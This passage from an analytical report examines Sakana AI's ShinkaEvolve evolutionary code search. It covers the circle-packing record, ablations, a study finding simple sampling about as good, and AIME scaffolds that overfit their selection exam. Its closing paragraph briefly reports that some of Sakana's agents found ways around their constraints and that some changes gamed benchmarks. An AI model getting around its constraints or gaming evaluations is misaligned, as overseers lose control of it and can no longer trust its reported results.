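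ShinkaEvolve's speedup is well documented, but its contribution to the team's first place is less clear, and most of the credit belongs to the team. Akiba reports that the faster solver added significantly to the team's score, but doesn't estimate the score without it. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026), a finalist entry for the 2026 Humies Awards in evolutionary computation, goes further and claims that the system gave the team a "decisive advantage". However, the ICFP Programming Contest's *Prizes* (2025) lists two teams, MOYOU and Unagi, under first prize. Unagi was also already a strong team. It had won in 2019, according to the contest's *Final Results* (2019), and its six members in 2025 included Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC.

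### A formula for training language models

Many large language models use a "mixture of experts". Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. The router can send too many tokens to the same few experts, so developers add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A penalty that is too strong can keep the experts from specializing.

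ShinkaEvolve started from a standard penalty that open models such as Qwen 3 use. Its best version keeps the old formula and adds this for each layer, averaged over all layers:

0.1 × s × Σ max(0, τ − f)

Here f is the share of tokens an expert receives, and the sum runs over the experts. The threshold τ is 6.4% of an even share, so an expert above that level adds nothing to the sum. The multiplier s ranges from 0.5, when the router spreads its choices evenly, to 1.5, when it concentrates them on one expert. Lange and colleagues argue that the old penalty can look satisfactory even when a few experts are almost idle, and that the new term penalizes this.

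Each trial trained a language model with 556 million parameters, 82 million of them active for each token, on about 2 billion tokens. Fitness combined the model's prediction error with the imbalance among its experts. Because each trial took so much computation, Lange and colleagues ran only 30, although their list of settings gives 20.

They then compared the old and new penalties in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, 404 million of them active, trained on just under 30 billion tokens. In its announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI reports that the new penalty reduced inefficient routing by 5.81% and improved results on seven benchmarks by an average of 1.73%. The new penalty did better at all three strengths tested. But Lange and colleagues caution that the large model had much the same architecture as the small one and that its training was limited. They did not test whether the benefit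 lasts in a much longer training run.

### What a user must supply, and how the software has changed

ShinkaEvolve needs a numerical score, so it suits tasks like making a solver faster or a route shorter, but not writing an essay or creating a design whose quality is a matter of judgment. In the 2025 version, someone who knew the problem also had to write the scoring script. Lange and colleagues list both requirements as limitations. They add that the balance between refining good programs and exploring new ones is largely fixed in advance, although the best balance may differ by task.

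In February 2026, Sakana made the software easier to set up by adding instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent can use one set, *shinka-setup*, to write the starting program and scoring script. The user still has to describe the task, name the measure of success and say whether higher or lower is better. A mistake in that description would direct the search toward the wrong goal.

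Other changes concern speed and cost. The original version generated proposals one at a time, each based on all the results so far. The current one can generate and test several at once, which Sakana says makes it five to ten times faster, but a model may propose a change before the latest results are in. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (2026), the page for the software package, also describes an optional spending limit and a default setting that takes price into account when choosing models. Since May 2026, users have been able to run the search through coding agents they already subscribe to, instead of paying for each model call.

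Sakana has also relaxed the duplicate check. It raised the default similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.99, and the software now uses a language model as a judge only if the user names one. A new option, off by default, lets ShinkaEvolve evolve both the programs and the instructions it gives the models.

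## Is ShinkaEvolve better than AlphaEvolve, and is its evolutionary search what helps?

ShinkaEvolve slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result on one well-known packing problem, but AlphaEvolve has a much longer list of achievements. No one appears to have compared the two using the same models and budget. In a 2026 study, two much simpler methods did about as well as ShinkaEvolve at the same cost, which suggests that ShinkaEvolve's evolutionary search adds little on the kinds of problems tested.

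### Design, access and range of results

ShinkaEvolve follows the basic design that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It adds the adaptive choice among models from several companies and the check for near-duplicates. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for quick, plentiful suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for better ones.

ShinkaEvolve is open source, so anyone can inspect or change its search. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, but Google opened the system to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

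Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 math problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. Google uses one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules throughout its data centers and says the rule recovers 0.7% of their computing resources.

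Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports newer results, including a 30% cut in one type of DNA-sequencing error and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. On a power-grid problem, AlphaEvolve helped an existing AI model find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are Google's own figures, but ShinkaEvolve has no comparable range of results. Google also has far more computing power and more problems of its own to try, so the wider range doesn't prove that AlphaEvolve's search method is better.

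### The circle-packing record

Sakana bases its claim to have beaten AlphaEvolve on a geometry puzzle. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

| Packing | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve, checker with slight tolerance | 2.6359831 |
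| The same packing, made exact | 2.6359828 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with exact checker | 2.6359777 |

ShinkaEvolve's best exact packing is about 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous best by about 0.07%.

ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run used a checker that tolerated errors of up to a millionth. Many circles touch in a good packing, and limited numerical precision can easily make two of them overlap slightly. The tolerance let such packings receive a score that the search could build on, when an exact checker would have rejected them. Lange and colleagues then shrank each radius by a hundred-millionth, which removed the overlaps and still left a better packing than AlphaEvolve's.

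The record is therefore genuine, but the 150-sample figure comes from the easier version of the task. With an exact checker, ShinkaEvolve needed more samples and ended with a slightly lower score. That run also generated proposals in parallel, without waiting for the latest results, so the checker may not be the only reason for the difference.

Lange and colleagues say in their announcement that ShinkaEvolve finds new algorithms "orders of magnitude more efficiently". Checking this would require knowing how many samples AlphaEvolve used on the same puzzle, which Google DeepMind does not appear to have published. Novikov and colleagues say that "thousands of LLM samples suffice", but they are describing AlphaEvolve in general, in contrast to an older system that used millions. Their progress charts show the computing budget only as a percentage.

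If AlphaEvolve used 1,000 samples, ShinkaEvolve needed about a seventh as many. AlphaEvolve would have had to use 15,000 for ShinkaEvolve to have a hundredfold advantage. Robert Lange, who led the ShinkaEvolve project, said in Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026) that many such systems sample about a thousand programs per task, which is near the low end of that range. AlphaEvolve can also make progress with fewer samples on some tasks. The retailer Coolblue told Google Cloud that AlphaEvolve had cut the error in its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 iterations.

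Some of ShinkaEvolve's advantage may come from its models. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, among others, which are newer than the two Gemini models in AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models.

ShinkaEvolve's record seems to stand, although other methods have since matched it to five decimal places. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) tried standard optimization software on similar puzzles. The user writes the rules as equations and inequalities, and the software searches for a solution without a language model. This approach beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 32 circles (2.93957 against 2.93794), but the paper lists no improvement for 26 circles in a square. Two of its five authors work for FICO, which sells one of the two programs they used.

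No one has proved that 2.63598 is the maximum sum of the radii. The circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, and for a given total area, the sum is largest when all the radii are equal. This gives an upper bound of √(26/π), or about 2.877, which is 9% above the record. The puzzle is now a beginner's exercise, and Google uses it in a tutorial for AlphaEvolve.

### Which parts of the search help?

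Lange and colleagues tested three parts of ShinkaEvolve on circle packing by replacing each with something simpler. Researchers call such tests ablations.

The first was the rule for choosing a parent, the program to change next. ShinkaEvolve's weighted rule did better than hill climbing, which always changes the best program so far. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled. Random search, which always changes the starting program and gets no feedback, did worst.

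Rejecting near-copies also helped substantially. Having a language model judge borderline cases added only a little, which fits Sakana's later decision to make that judge optional.

The benefit of adaptive model choice is less clear. Lange and colleagues say in a figure caption that it "slightly improves" on picking models at random from a fixed list, but in the main text they say it "significantly outperforms" both that method and a single model. Their text doesn't give scores or a number of repeated runs that would settle the matter. The single model was GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, so a mixed group may have beaten it simply by including better models.

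In a similar test of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues gave the language models the same starting program every time, and results got worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Both teams found that building on earlier programs works better than ignoring them. But these tests removed only one part of a complex system at a time, so they cannot show whether a much simpler system would do as well.

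### A test against two simple methods

In February 2026, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They used nine math problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and allowed each method $20 in model fees per problem.

Their first baseline, random sampling, repeatedly sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, starts with a batch of 20 programs. For each program in the next batch, it shows the model three programs from the previous batch, along with their scores. It picks the three at random from those that ran successfully, so it doesn't favor higher-scoring ones. After ten batches, it starts again from scratch.

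ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations per problem, using three Gemini 2.5 models. The table gives the best result from each method, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
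| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
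| 26-circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three, so it was about as good as ShinkaEvolve. Both baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, though Sakana has since made ShinkaEvolve faster.

ShinkaEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on the uncertainty inequality, the distance ratio and circle packing. The paper's summary row lists four such problems, but its entries support only these three. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal-sized spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget.

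The study's main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed several results. ShinkaEvolve was also limited to Gemini models, although Sakana recommends mixing models from several companies. However, the researchers did adjust some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

The people who did this work have ties to Sakana. Gideoni did part of it as an intern there, Risi works there, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. These ties would more likely bias the results toward ShinkaEvolve than against it, and Lange's help makes a faulty setup less likely.

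*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier workshop version by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. The later count of four supersedes that figure.

### Problem formulation and prompts

Gideoni, Risi and Gal concluded that how people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. Their clearest example is the uncertainty inequality, in which a program looks for a function with certain properties. AlphaEvolve searched among functions made of up to four terms and improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed up to eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

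Knowledge in the prompt also made a difference. On circle packing, random sampling reached only 2.632 with a bare prompt. It reached ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 within 1,000 samples when the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centers. ShinkaEvolve's original starting program included such a function.

But a helpful starting program can also lead the search to worse solutions. The original program arranged the circles in rings, and two of three ShinkaEvolve runs that started from it with a bare prompt ended in worse packings. All three runs succeeded when they started from a minimal program. All three also succeeded from the original program when the prompt included Sakana's description of good and bad solutions. Lange likewise said in his interview that a highly optimized starting program can trap the search, while a poor one leaves more room for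 variety.

AlphaEvolve's users have had similar experiences. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems and noted that whether it made progress could depend on a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

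These findings come mostly from problems where a model can write a complete program in one reply. They may not apply to improving a large existing program, such as the maze solver from the ICFP contest. No one appears to have tested whether simple sampling would have found the same speedup there.

### An agent for math problems

ShinkaEvolve also designed a scaffold for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question competition. The scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question, and the best design used seven calls. The model first solves the problem three times, each time in the role of a different expert. It then checks each solution as a skeptical reviewer and combines the results as an editor.

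Lange and colleagues chose this design based on its results on the 2024 exam. They report that it beat hand-made scaffolds, including majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. They also report gains on the 2023 and 2025 exams and with three other models.

On the 2025 exam, however, Gideoni, Risi and Gal found that majority voting did better than every scaffold that automated search produced. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two exams for those scaffolds, but by only about 5% for majority voting.

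They blame how the search picks a winner. ShinkaEvolve tested each scaffold on the 30 questions only three times, so the scores were noisy. They estimate that reducing the typical random error to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repeats, which implies an error of about two points with three repeats. ShinkaEvolve tested around 60 scaffolds. If all 60 were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about five points better than it really was.

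The researchers tested each scaffold ten times and found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and one from random sampling. They then changed the selection method to test promising scaffolds further before the final choice. With this change, random sampling produced a scaffold about as good as majority voting with ten answers, but no better.

### Comparisons with other open systems

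ShinkaEvolve does fairly well against other open-source systems, although the evidence is thin. Gideoni, Risi and Gal got one of them, OpenEvolve, to work on six of their nine problems. OpenEvolve tied with ShinkaEvolve on two of the six and did worse on the other four, but it used different models and fewer generations.

Wizwand's leaderboard *Open Problem Solving on Circle Packing Rect. (test)* lists May 2026 results for four systems that all used GPT-5 to pack circles into a rectangle. ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.335, ahead of GEPA (2.326) and OpenEvolve (2.267) but behind BES (2.349). ShinkaEvolve's best packing scored 2.358, below the 2.3658 listed for AlphaEvolve with a large computing budget.

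*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a newer system of that name beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. Its developers ran the comparison, and they knew how to tune their own system better than the other two.

Lange and colleagues, who developed ShinkaEvolve, do not appear to have published a reply to the baselines study. In their entry for the 2026 Humies Awards, they repeat that the AIME scaffolds beat majority voting and that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of evaluations, but they do not mention the study.

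### Sakana's wider claims

Lange agrees that the choice of problem matters. In his Machine Learning Street Talk interview, he argued that solving one problem often requires inventing a different one first. His example was the tolerant circle checker, an easier substitute that led to an exact record. People came up with that substitute, and ShinkaEvolve cannot invent one itself. Lange called this a big limitation and suggested that future systems should evolve problems and solutions together.

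In June 2026, Sakana AI announced a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to develop AI systems that improve their successors. It presents ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent as foundations for this work and as examples of progress "through ideas, not just compute". It argues that methods needing few samples would let Japan and other countries build advanced AI without the largest data centers.

ALE-Agent is a poor example of efficiency. Sakana says the agent won AHC058 by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference", meaning not by running its models more. But in the same announcement, Sakana credits the win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", and the agent made thousands of model calls during the contest. The case for ShinkaEvolve's efficiency rests largely on its circle-packing result, which took 150 samples, and in the baselines study simple sampling did about as well for the same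 money.

ShinkaEvolve's formula for training mixture-of-experts models is closer to self-improvement, because better training can produce better models. But recursive improvement would require those models to find further improvements, and Sakana has not reported that.

Sakana also lists failures it has seen in its own systems. Some changes did well on benchmarks but failed in real use, and some agents found ways around their constraints. The AIME scaffold had a mild version of the first problem, since it looked better on the exam used to select it than on a later one.
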